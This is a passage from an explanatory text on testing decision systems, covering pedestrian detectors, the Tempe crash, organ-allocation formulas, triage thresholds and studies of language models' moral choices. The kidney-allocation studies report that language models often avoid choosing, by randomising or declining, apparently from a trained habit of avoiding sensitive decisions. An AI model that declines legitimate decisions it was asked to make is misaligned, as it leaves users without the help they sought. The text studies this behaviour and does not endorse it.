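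The two kinds of system do differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's records and the software's scores to find the problem with cost. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and others built a web calculator for the liver score, and Sarah Meredith used it to discover how heavily age counted. She had asked the health service for an explanation several times, and it had told her she would not understand.

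## Testing before release: missed people, error thresholds and simulated cases

Before release, an assessor can look for faults like those in the UK liver score. It makes sense to follow the order in which the system works, checking first whom the inputs miss, then where the threshold sits, and then what happens when the system runs on simulated cases. The inputs come first because a simulation that assumes perfect information will not reveal errors in the inputs.

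### People the detectors miss

The camera software in a driving system draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers count a person as missed if no box overlaps the person's true outline box by more than half (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the miss rate, the share of people missed, for eight widely studied pedestrian detectors, using 8,311 street images from four public collections. Two people separately labelled the pedestrians as child or adult and as male or female, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements.

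On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. Li and colleagues call the rate for children "20.14% higher", but the gap is 20.14 percentage points, and the detectors missed children about 85 per cent more often than adults.

Four of the eight detectors show why an assessor needs each group's own miss rate as well as the gap:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
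|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

Children would be safer with Faster R-CNN, which missed about a quarter of them, than with CSP, which missed half. But a developer who judged fairness only by the gap would choose CSP, because it had the smallest gap of the eight detectors.

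The main cause is probably size, since children fill fewer pixels. Suppose a detector only picks up people who reach a certain height in the image. If it first picks up a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres, it will first pick up a 1.1-metre child at about 39 metres. A car travelling at 14 metres per second would then have 1.5 seconds less to brake for the child.

The average gaps by sex and skin tone were small, at 1.19 and 0.44 points, but both varied. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. Three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three others missed dark-skinned people slightly more often. The skin-tone labels came from a single US collection, because the European images contained too few dark-skinned people. An assessor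 should not assume that a new detector will show the same small gap.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with random subsets of the adults, down to a fifth of them, and the gap remained. It is harder to tell how far still images predict what happens on the road. Cars often combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and their sensors record the same person many times. If a detector had a 44 per cent chance of missing a child in each image, independently of the other images, it would miss the child in ten images in a row about 3 times in 10,000. Real images are not independent, because a child who is too small or half hidden in one is usually still so in the next. The study is therefore good evidence about which people need closer testing, but it does not show how many of them a car would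 hit.

Detection depends on which parts of a pedestrian's body are visible, as well as on age and sex. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They used existing records of each person's joints to determine posture and which body parts were hidden. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. A person stepping out from behind a parked car, with only the head and chest visible, is therefore especially hard to detect.

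The detectors' miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people in mid-stride. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. Someone side-on to a car is often crossing in front of it. These gaps persisted when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded the smaller figures, so size alone does not explain them.

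### The crash in Tempe

Sensors can register a person in good time and the car can still hit them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a test car running Uber's driving software killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded:

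| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
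| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it predicted her path from the usual goal for each type of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and treated unknown objects as stationary.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Geisslinger's planner can give less weight to the safety of someone who breaks a traffic rule. Uber's software did not discount Herzberg's safety in this way, but its designers had built in an expectation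 that people cross at crosswalks, and she was crossing elsewhere.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the sensors had registered an object. An assessor also has to compare the predicted path with the real one, and include people who cross in the wrong place, push bicycles or use wheelchairs.

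### Blood tests that misjudge patients

Medical software can misjudge a patient from a blood test, much as a driving system can misjudge a pedestrian from a camera image. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function.

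In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier had an official estimate of 20.9, so they earned no waiting time. If their estimate without the multiplier was falling by 2 a year, the multiplier delayed the start of their waiting time by about 16 months.

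OPTN banned race-based estimates of kidney function from its kidney policy in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation, and to apply for earlier start dates for them. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had gained waiting time, an average of about two years each. The correction could not help people who had died waiting or had never joined the list.

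Removing race from the equation did not eliminate its errors. The researchers who developed a replacement in 2021 compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation had overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 units, while the new one underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9. An underestimate helps a patient on a waiting list, but it may also lead a doctor to judge a useful drug unsafe and withhold it. Adding cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle, makes the estimate more accurate.

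Creatinine caused a different problem in the formula that ranks US liver patients by how ill they are, known as MELD. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. By the 2021 kidney equation, a 55-year-old man with a reading of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre and a 55-year-old woman with a reading of 1.2 have almost the same kidney function. But the older liver formula gave the man

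9.57 × ln(1.5 / 1.2) ≈ 2.1

more points for the same degree of kidney trouble, which moved him up the list. A version in use since July 2023 adds 1.33 points for women, among other changes. This compensates for an average difference between the sexes. It does nothing for a frail man who has also lost muscle, and he may be just as ill as his score suggests he is not.

Developers made the kidney equation fairer by removing a group term and the liver formula fairer by adding one. As with the software that predicted medical costs, an assessor has to compare the score's estimate with a better measurement of the same thing, separately for each group.

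### What a threshold costs

Once the inputs are sound, the assessor can examine the threshold. Sensitivity and specificity describe its effect in an emergency department. Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 10,000 emergency visits are critical, and managers are considering lowering the threshold so that the software flags more people.

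| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 70% |
| Critical patients found | 180 | 190 |
| Critical patients missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 2,940 |

The change finds 10 more critical patients and produces 980 more false alarms, or 98 for each patient found. It is worthwhile only if missing a critical patient is at least 98 times as bad as a false alarm. A five-point gain in sensitivity for a ten-point loss in specificity sounds like a much closer decision, because the percentages don't show that there are 49 times as many non-critical patients as critical ones.

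A ratio of 98 may well be acceptable if a false alarm only means that a nurse spends five minutes repeating some measurements. The 980 false alarms would then take about 82 hours of work, which is modest compared with the benefit of finding ten people who might otherwise have collapsed in the waiting room. If each alarm takes up a doctor and a bed, other patients will wait longer and some of them will get worse, so each false alarm does more harm as the number of alarms rises. Staff may also respond more slowly as the proportion of real emergencies falls, here from about one alarm in 12 to one in 16.

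The same change in threshold can add a different number of false alarms per additional patient found at another hospital. If only 50 of 10,000 visits are critical and the two pairs of percentages stay the same, the lower threshold finds 2.5 more patients and adds 995 false alarms, or 398 for each additional patient found.

The totals also don't show which patients are missed. Suppose 50 of the 200 critical patients are elderly people with less typical symptoms. The software could find 140 of the other 150 but only 40 of these 50, and still have an overall sensitivity of 90 per cent. The elderly patients, a quarter of the critical group, would then account for half of the missed cases.

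### What studies of AI triage have measured

A systematic review published in October (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) covered 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Its main measured result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874, pooled from four studies of adults in emergency departments. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen critical patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-critical one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The four studies differed so much that Ashour and El-Banna would expect a new study's AUC to fall anywhere between about 0.80 and 0.92.

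In each of the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted model did better than the alternative, by 0.065 to 0.120. This is reasonable evidence that such software can rank adults by risk. Only two studies provide evidence for children, and few of the models had been thoroughly tested at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their data.

A hospital cannot choose a threshold from the AUC alone, even if the AUC is high. Both columns in the invented example could describe the same software with the same AUC, because changing the threshold does not change how the software ranks patients. A good ranking also does not show that patients fare better, because that depends partly on how staff respond to alarms.

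In their review, Ashour and El-Banna calculated that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 more false alarms. They label these figures as exploratory, and they projected them from assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set their thresholds rather than counting them in observed patients.

The projections imply at most 10 extra false alarms for each patient found, compared with 98 in the invented example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the example involves moving the threshold of one piece of software, while the review's projection involves replacing conventional triage with software that ranks patients better. The gain also depends on how good the existing triage is, since a hospital that now misses 20 critical patients per 10,000 visits cannot prevent 38 misses.

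### Braking thresholds

Pedestrian detectors involve the same trade-off, because developers can set them to ignore detections below a certain confidence score. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that raising this cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one detector, F2DNet, from 11.4 to 39.5 per cent. The gap in miss rate between people with their legs together and people in mid-stride also grew, from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points. A developer who raises the cut-off to stop a car braking for shadows therefore also changes which pedestrians the car is likely to miss.

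Uber's engineers faced this choice with emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

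The rule gave no value to a slower collision, although a pedestrian is far more likely to survive one. It also relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, which made a miss seem less harmful. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. An assessor estimating the harm from a missed case has to check whether the human backup assumed in the estimate will be paying attention.

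### Why test driving cannot show that deaths are rare

Road tests are useful for finding common faults, but deaths are too rare for a test fleet to measure. Let *r* be the number of deaths per mile with human drivers, and suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it completes *n* miles without a death is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*).

To have 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, the assessor needs a run so long that a car with the human rate would get through it without a death only one time in 20. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives

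*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

NHTSA, the national road safety agency, gives the latest US rate in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release. It estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, so *n* is about 294 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than 13 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, and got 275 million miles.

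This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, even by pure bad luck, the distance required rises to about 465 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the car's death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require the fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Developers would change the software many times during that period, and each substantial change would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

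The answer also depends on which human rate the assessor picks. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives estimates by year and by state. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
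|---|---|---|
| United States, January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| Mississippi, January to March 2026 | 1.60 | 188 million |
| Massachusetts, January to March 2026 | 0.49 | 612 million |
| US pedestrians only, 2025 | 0.20 | 1.5 billion |

A company that tested its cars in Massachusetts but compared them with the national rate could pass even if its cars were twice as dangerous as local drivers. The last row matters most for judging who bears the risk. Showing that a car is no more deadly to pedestrians takes about five times as many miles as showing that it is no more deadly overall, and child pedestrians would require even more. Road tests provide the least evidence about the groups that detectors miss most often.

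Injury rates can be tested with far fewer miles. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car might avoid most minor crashes and still fail in the rare situations that cause deaths. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive enough miles for its crash rates to be informative, but by then the cars have long been on public roads.

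### Replaying crashes

Simulation lets an assessor concentrate on dangerous moments. In crash reconstruction, engineers use police reports, skid marks, video and vehicle data to estimate where everyone was in the seconds before a real collision. They then replace one of the vehicles with a simulated car that uses the new software, and run the scene again. The software can take the role of the driver who caused the conflict or the one who had to respond to it. Responding is the harder test, because a car can avoid causing many of these conflicts simply by obeying the speed limit and stopping at red lights.

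Engineers also put a model of an attentive human driver through the same scene, because avoiding a crash that a drunk or distracted person had is not a high standard. The model watches the road constantly, reacts after a set delay and then brakes or steers. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, which can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 14 metres to brake to a stop. A model driver who reacts in 1 second travels another 14 metres first and stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. A model driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at 8.4 metres per second. An assessor using the 1.5-second delay would therefore excuse software that hit the pedestrian at that speed, while an assessor using the 1-second delay would fail it. Because the choice of delay affects how much danger pedestrians have to accept, it deserves as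 much debate as any moral weight in a planner.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison of this kind in 2022, based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When the simulated vehicle had to respond to someone else's mistake, the attentive driver model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. This is encouraging because the model, unlike real drivers, never looks away from the road. But there were only 16 cases, so the difference is two crashes, and the company was testing its own product.

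Human crashes are also a biased sample of dangerous situations, because they leave out situations that people handle easily but software does not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact, so with an ordinary attentive driver there might have been no crash to put in the library. An assessor therefore also needs near-misses and invented scenes, including some built around the people whom detectors miss.

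Replaying a crash that the developers have already studied proves even less. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then, engineers had changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed. The replay suggests that they had fixed this fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Reconstructions are also limited because, as in the simulations of risk-sharing planners, other road users usually follow their original paths however the car behaves.

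Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate how often failures and hazards coincide. Their simulated car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going fast, and whether a hazard requires braking. They took the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the software may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it, and an overlooked hazard may end in an accident or resolve itself. Engineers can change one number, such as the chance of overlooking a hazard, and see how much the accident rate changes.

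The model simplifies severity by counting an accident as serious only if the car is travelling faster than 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). Popov and colleagues chose this threshold for collisions between cars, where it is reasonable, but a pedestrian can easily die at a lower speed. If a developer used the model unchanged for city streets, it would record some pedestrian deaths as minor accidents and make the software look safer for pedestrians than it is.

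### Replaying a waiting list

Transplant services can test a new rule by simulating it on past patients and donors. The simulation starts with everyone on the waiting list on a given day and steps through the dates on which new patients joined and organs became available. For each organ, it ranks the patients under the new rule, estimates whether the first patient's surgeon would accept the offer, and offers it to the next patient if not. The recipient leaves the list, and the others get better, get worse or die before the next organ arrives. Researchers run the simulation many times and compare the number of deaths under each rule, in total and for each group.

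An invented case shows the method and its main difficulty. Three patients are waiting for a transplant, and one liver that would suit any of them arrives on each of days 10, 40 and 70. Without a transplant, Ann will die on day 30, Ben on day 60 and Carl on day 90. Carl joined the list first, then Ben, then Ann. Under a simple queue, Carl gets the first liver, Ann dies on day 30, and Ben gets the second. If each liver goes to the most urgent patient, Ann, Ben and Carl each get one in turn and all three live.

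The comparison depends on when Carl would have died without a transplant. If the queue was the rule in force, he received one on day 10, so the records cannot show that date, and the researchers have to estimate it from similar patients who kept waiting. Suppose he would have died on day 65 instead of day 90. The urgency rule would still give the first two livers to Ann and Ben, but Carl would die five days before the third arrived, so each rule would lead to one death. The more a new rule differs from the old one, the more of these estimates the simulation needs.

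People also change their behaviour when the rules change. Surgeons may turn down fewer livers if they expect to wait longer for the next offer, and hospitals may order more tests if a particular result earns points. A simulation that uses acceptance rates from the old system leaves out these changes. Researchers can at least vary those rates and see whether the new rule still performs better.

They also have to choose carefully which model determines when simulated patients die. If the simulation uses the same survival model that the score uses to rank patients, it cannot expose a fault in that model. The original UK liver score predicted that having cancer would lengthen a patient's life on the waiting list. In a simulation that relied on this prediction, patients with cancer would have survived longer, and ranking them low would have looked like the right decision.

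## Testing language models on transplant, triage and driving choices

A language model can generate written reasons for a choice that something else may have produced, such as the order in which the question listed the patients. These reasons make the model look easier to check than a motion planner or an allocation score, but before relying on them, assessors have to test the choices directly by comparing them with people's choices and by changing one detail of the question at a time.

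Most of these tests use simplified cases. The researchers want to know what values a model's advice reflects when a doctor or patient asks for it, and they don't propose letting a chatbot allocate organs.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine language models questions that earlier researchers had put to people. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since overtaken by newer ones. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney. In the first set of 14 questions, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and each model answered the set 60 times.

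When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people's choices less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred those with more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but no longer matched people's choices when age and drinking also varied.

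The second set used the eight patient types from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. The types differed in age, drinking and past skin cancer. Every model agreed with the 289 people surveyed on which two types ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. For the four types in between, many models prioritized light drinking over youth, while people did the opposite.

Some models decided by a single attribute, regardless of the others. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so they preferred a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past skin cancer to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. The weights that Freedman and colleagues fitted to people's answers imply that about two thirds of people would choose the 70-year-old. Yet a rule that always favours the younger patient, and otherwise follows the human ranking, differs from that ranking on only one of the 28 possible pairs, so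 it would score 96 per cent if assessed by the share of pairs on which it agrees with the majority.

Dickerson and colleagues also used the easy and controversial pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people on the easy pairs but often went against the majority on the controversial ones. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity. This consistent difference matters because a hospital that relied on one model would favour the same kinds of patient in every contested case. A single disagreement with a majority of 53 per cent matters less, since it is hardly an error.

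### Certainty and coin flips

Across the 14 questions, people went against the majority in 17.3 per cent of their answers, but each model went against its own usual choice in only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin, which people in the original study by McElfresh and colleagues had chosen about 30 per cent of the time. The models hardly used it, and they still rarely avoided a choice when the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

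Dickerson and colleagues see this certainty as a failing because it hides reasonable disagreement. Whether they are right depends on what the model is for. Software that ranks patients should be consistent, because giving the same pair a different answer on different days would be arbitrary. If the model advises an ethics committee, a firm answer is misleading when people are evenly split. Even then, telling the committee how people divide and why would be more useful than answering at random in proportion to people's views.

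The researchers tried to correct the models by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples. They used 132 people's answers to 40 questions each, training four fairly small open models on each person's first 30 answers and testing them on the last ten. Before fine-tuning, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 per cent of people's choices between two patients, not much better than guessing. After fine-tuning, it predicted 77 per cent. When a coin flip was offered as a third option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent.

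A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well after learning from the same answers. It scored 78 per cent without the coin flip and 64 per cent with it. A designer who only wants to predict which patient people would pick therefore gains almost nothing by using a language model. People disagree about the same pair of patients, so no predictor given only that pair could get every answer right. If a fifth of people reject the majority's choice on each question, the highest possible score is 80 per cent.

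Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as the person. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

### When blame is the only difference

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, using newer models and a different question. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations.

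In the kidney scenario, Patient A had no harmful habit. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, but had stopped after the diagnosis, was unlikely to relapse and could expect to live as long as Patient A after a transplant. People in an earlier study gave the kidney to Patient A in 67.6 per cent of answers and to Patient B in 3.2 per cent, and left the choice to chance in the rest. The models with reasoning chose Patient A in 9.4 per cent of answers, and those without it in 24.7 per cent. Nearly all the models' other answers were "decide randomly".

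Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never randomised. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of trials, which few people did.

The researchers also asked for agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and varied whether Patient B could have known that the habit was dangerous. People's answers barely differed between these versions, so a single average represents them.

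| Statement | People | Models, if the patient knew the risk | Models, if the patient could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by the patient's habit would be unfair | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| The patient was responsible for the habit | 6.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| The patient was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| It is the patient's own fault if someone else gets the kidney | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

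When the patient knew the risk, the models and people held the patient about equally responsible for the kidney failure, but the models gave the kidney to Patient A in only 24.2 per cent of those cases. They did so in 7.5 per cent of cases when the patient had no easy way of knowing. Hosseini and colleagues call this difference between judging and acting the judgment-consequence gap. They also found that the models excused a patient who had been falsely reassured about as readily as one who had never heard of the risk, and that it made little difference whether a person or an AI had reassured them.

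The gap isn't evidence that the models were wrong. The complete lives system of Persad and colleagues uses a lottery between roughly equal patients, and the two patients in this scenario differ only in past smoking. Many doctors would also object to withholding a kidney as a penalty for smoking. The finding matters because a doctor who reads a model's answer that a patient is responsible may wrongly expect its recommendation to follow from that answer.

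### Why one study found coin flips and the other did not

Hosseini and Khanna worked on both studies, so they had good reason to explain why models that almost never flipped a coin in the first randomised most of the time in the second. Wording was an obvious suspect. They reran the question on five models with four versions of the third option:

| Third option | Share of answers that chose it |
|---|---|
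| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

Offering a coin flip made little difference, so the wording does not explain the conflict between the two studies. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that it comes from how the patients differed. In the first study, they differed in ways that people commonly accept as relevant, such as age, dependants and health. In the second, they differed only in blame, which the models did not use to choose between them.

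This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the first study included pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank before diagnosis, and the models usually chose the lighter drinker. The statement about prognosis may explain much of the difference between the studies. If a model is told only that one patient drinks heavily, it can treat the drinking as a sign that the new kidney will fail sooner. The second study ruled this out by stating that the patients had equal life expectancy. The studies also used different models, except for Llama 3.3. Running the same models on the same pair, with and without the sentence about life expectancy, would help separate these explanations.

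The size of the effect also depends on the format. In the main experiment, each model answered a long series of similar scenarios in one conversation, as the human participants had in one session. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent. They say the long format did not inflate the main patterns, but it did increase the share of random choices. A doctor would probably ask about one case, so 64 per cent is the better guide to what a doctor would see.

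To find out why the models randomised, Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 trials, the model rated the patient highly responsible but still left the choice to chance. In 97 per cent of these, the text acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment, so the models are unlikely to have overlooked the patient's behaviour. This is weaker evidence that fairness determined the choice, because almost anyone justifying a random draw will mention fairness, and the researchers sorted the texts by keyword search. The GPT models provided only a rationale written for the reader, because OpenAI does not release their raw reasoning.

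A commitment to fair lotteries cannot explain why 59 per cent took "decline to choose", because declining does not give the patients equal chances. Some of the randomising may instead come from a habit of avoiding sensitive decisions, which developers encourage when they train models not to discriminate.

### Driving dilemmas and the size of the model

Kazuhiro Takemoto has run a similar comparison for driving. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas of the Moral Machine type. Takemoto calculated its AMCE for each of the nine factors and measured how far the nine values lay from the human ones:

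*D* = √(Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²).

A *D* of 0 would mean that the model's average preferences were identical to those of the website's visitors. Larger models came closer, roughly following

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10),

where *S* is the number of parameters. Multiplying *S* by ten multiplies *D* by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, so the distance falls by about 21 per cent. Halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and the release date added nothing once Takemoto allowed for size. That second result is tentative, because 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025 and developers do not publish the sizes of commercial models, which Takemoto had to take from published estimates.

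Reasoning also brought models, mainly small ones, closer to people. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30 per cent for a model with one billion parameters, 20 per cent at ten billion and 9 per cent at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 550 billion.

Reasoning had a different effect in the kidney study. It raised the models' ratings of how responsible a patient was for the illness and for missing the transplant, which brought the ratings closer to people's. But it also increased the share of random choices from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent, which moved the models further from people's choices. Two of the seven models account for most of that rise, since the other five almost never chose Patient A, with or without reasoning.

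The available options may explain part of the contrast. The driving dilemmas don't allow a random choice, so a reasoning model still has to pick a side, and the human data come from people under the same restriction. A reasoning model might also move towards equal treatment in driving if the test allowed it, as most people did in Bigman and Gray's study. Model size could matter too, because the kidney study used several leading models, for which Takemoto's equation would predict little benefit from reasoning. Turning on reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's moral choices more human.

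### Giving the model a persona

Instructions can change a model's choices more than its size does. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a man, a very religious person or someone earning less than $10,000 a year. They then compared the answers with those of real respondents from the same group.

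Political personas had the greatest effect. Real conservatives and progressives answered the Moral Machine in much the same way, but GPT-4o's choices differed sharply between the two personas. It favoured people of high status when playing a conservative and people of low status when playing a progressive. No group of real respondents showed this reversal. GPT-4o's distance from people was 0.85 without a persona, and its distance from real progressives when it played one was 36 per cent higher, at 1.16. By Takemoto's formula, that increase is larger than the reduction expected from making a model ten times larger.

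Personas usually helped GPT-3.5, an older model, whose choices were closer to people's with 13 of the 14 personas than without one. All three models are now old, and newer ones may caricature less. Still, adding a line to a model's instructions about whom it should serve may change its choices, so a developer who tested the model before adding the line has reason to test it again.

### Changing one detail in an emergency record

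In emergency triage, a counterfactual test can show whether a model responds to something it should ignore. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announced one such test, published by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine. Alexander (2026) describes the method and results in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. The researchers took real records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later got worse. The researchers asked several language models which patient to see first, then added a detail to the summary of the patient who got worse and asked again. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

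When the records were neutral, the models picked the patient who would deteriorate well over half the time. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons, and did some harm with every model and both hospitals' records. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5 per cent. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

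Using real outcomes is clearly better than asking whether a model agrees with a panel of doctors. But the added detail was not part of the real patient's case. If frequent visitors really were less likely to deteriorate than other people with the same symptoms, a model that had learned this would also switch, and the test would count it as harm. Comparing wordings helps with this problem, because a change of tone gives no medical reason to wait. Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral versions of the same idea in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This control is imperfect, because one neutral phrase, "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", also suggests that the patient is more ill. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) also tests stigmatising language in written cases, along with instructions meant to reduce its effect.

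A hospital that repeats such a test needs to allow for chance, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model picks the right patient in 750 of 1,000 pairs. After the hospital adds a label, 90 right answers become wrong and 30 wrong answers become right, a net loss of 60. If asking again without the label switches 25 answers in each direction, about 25 of the 90 new errors would probably have happened anyway, so the net loss of 60 is a fairer estimate of the label's effect than the 90.

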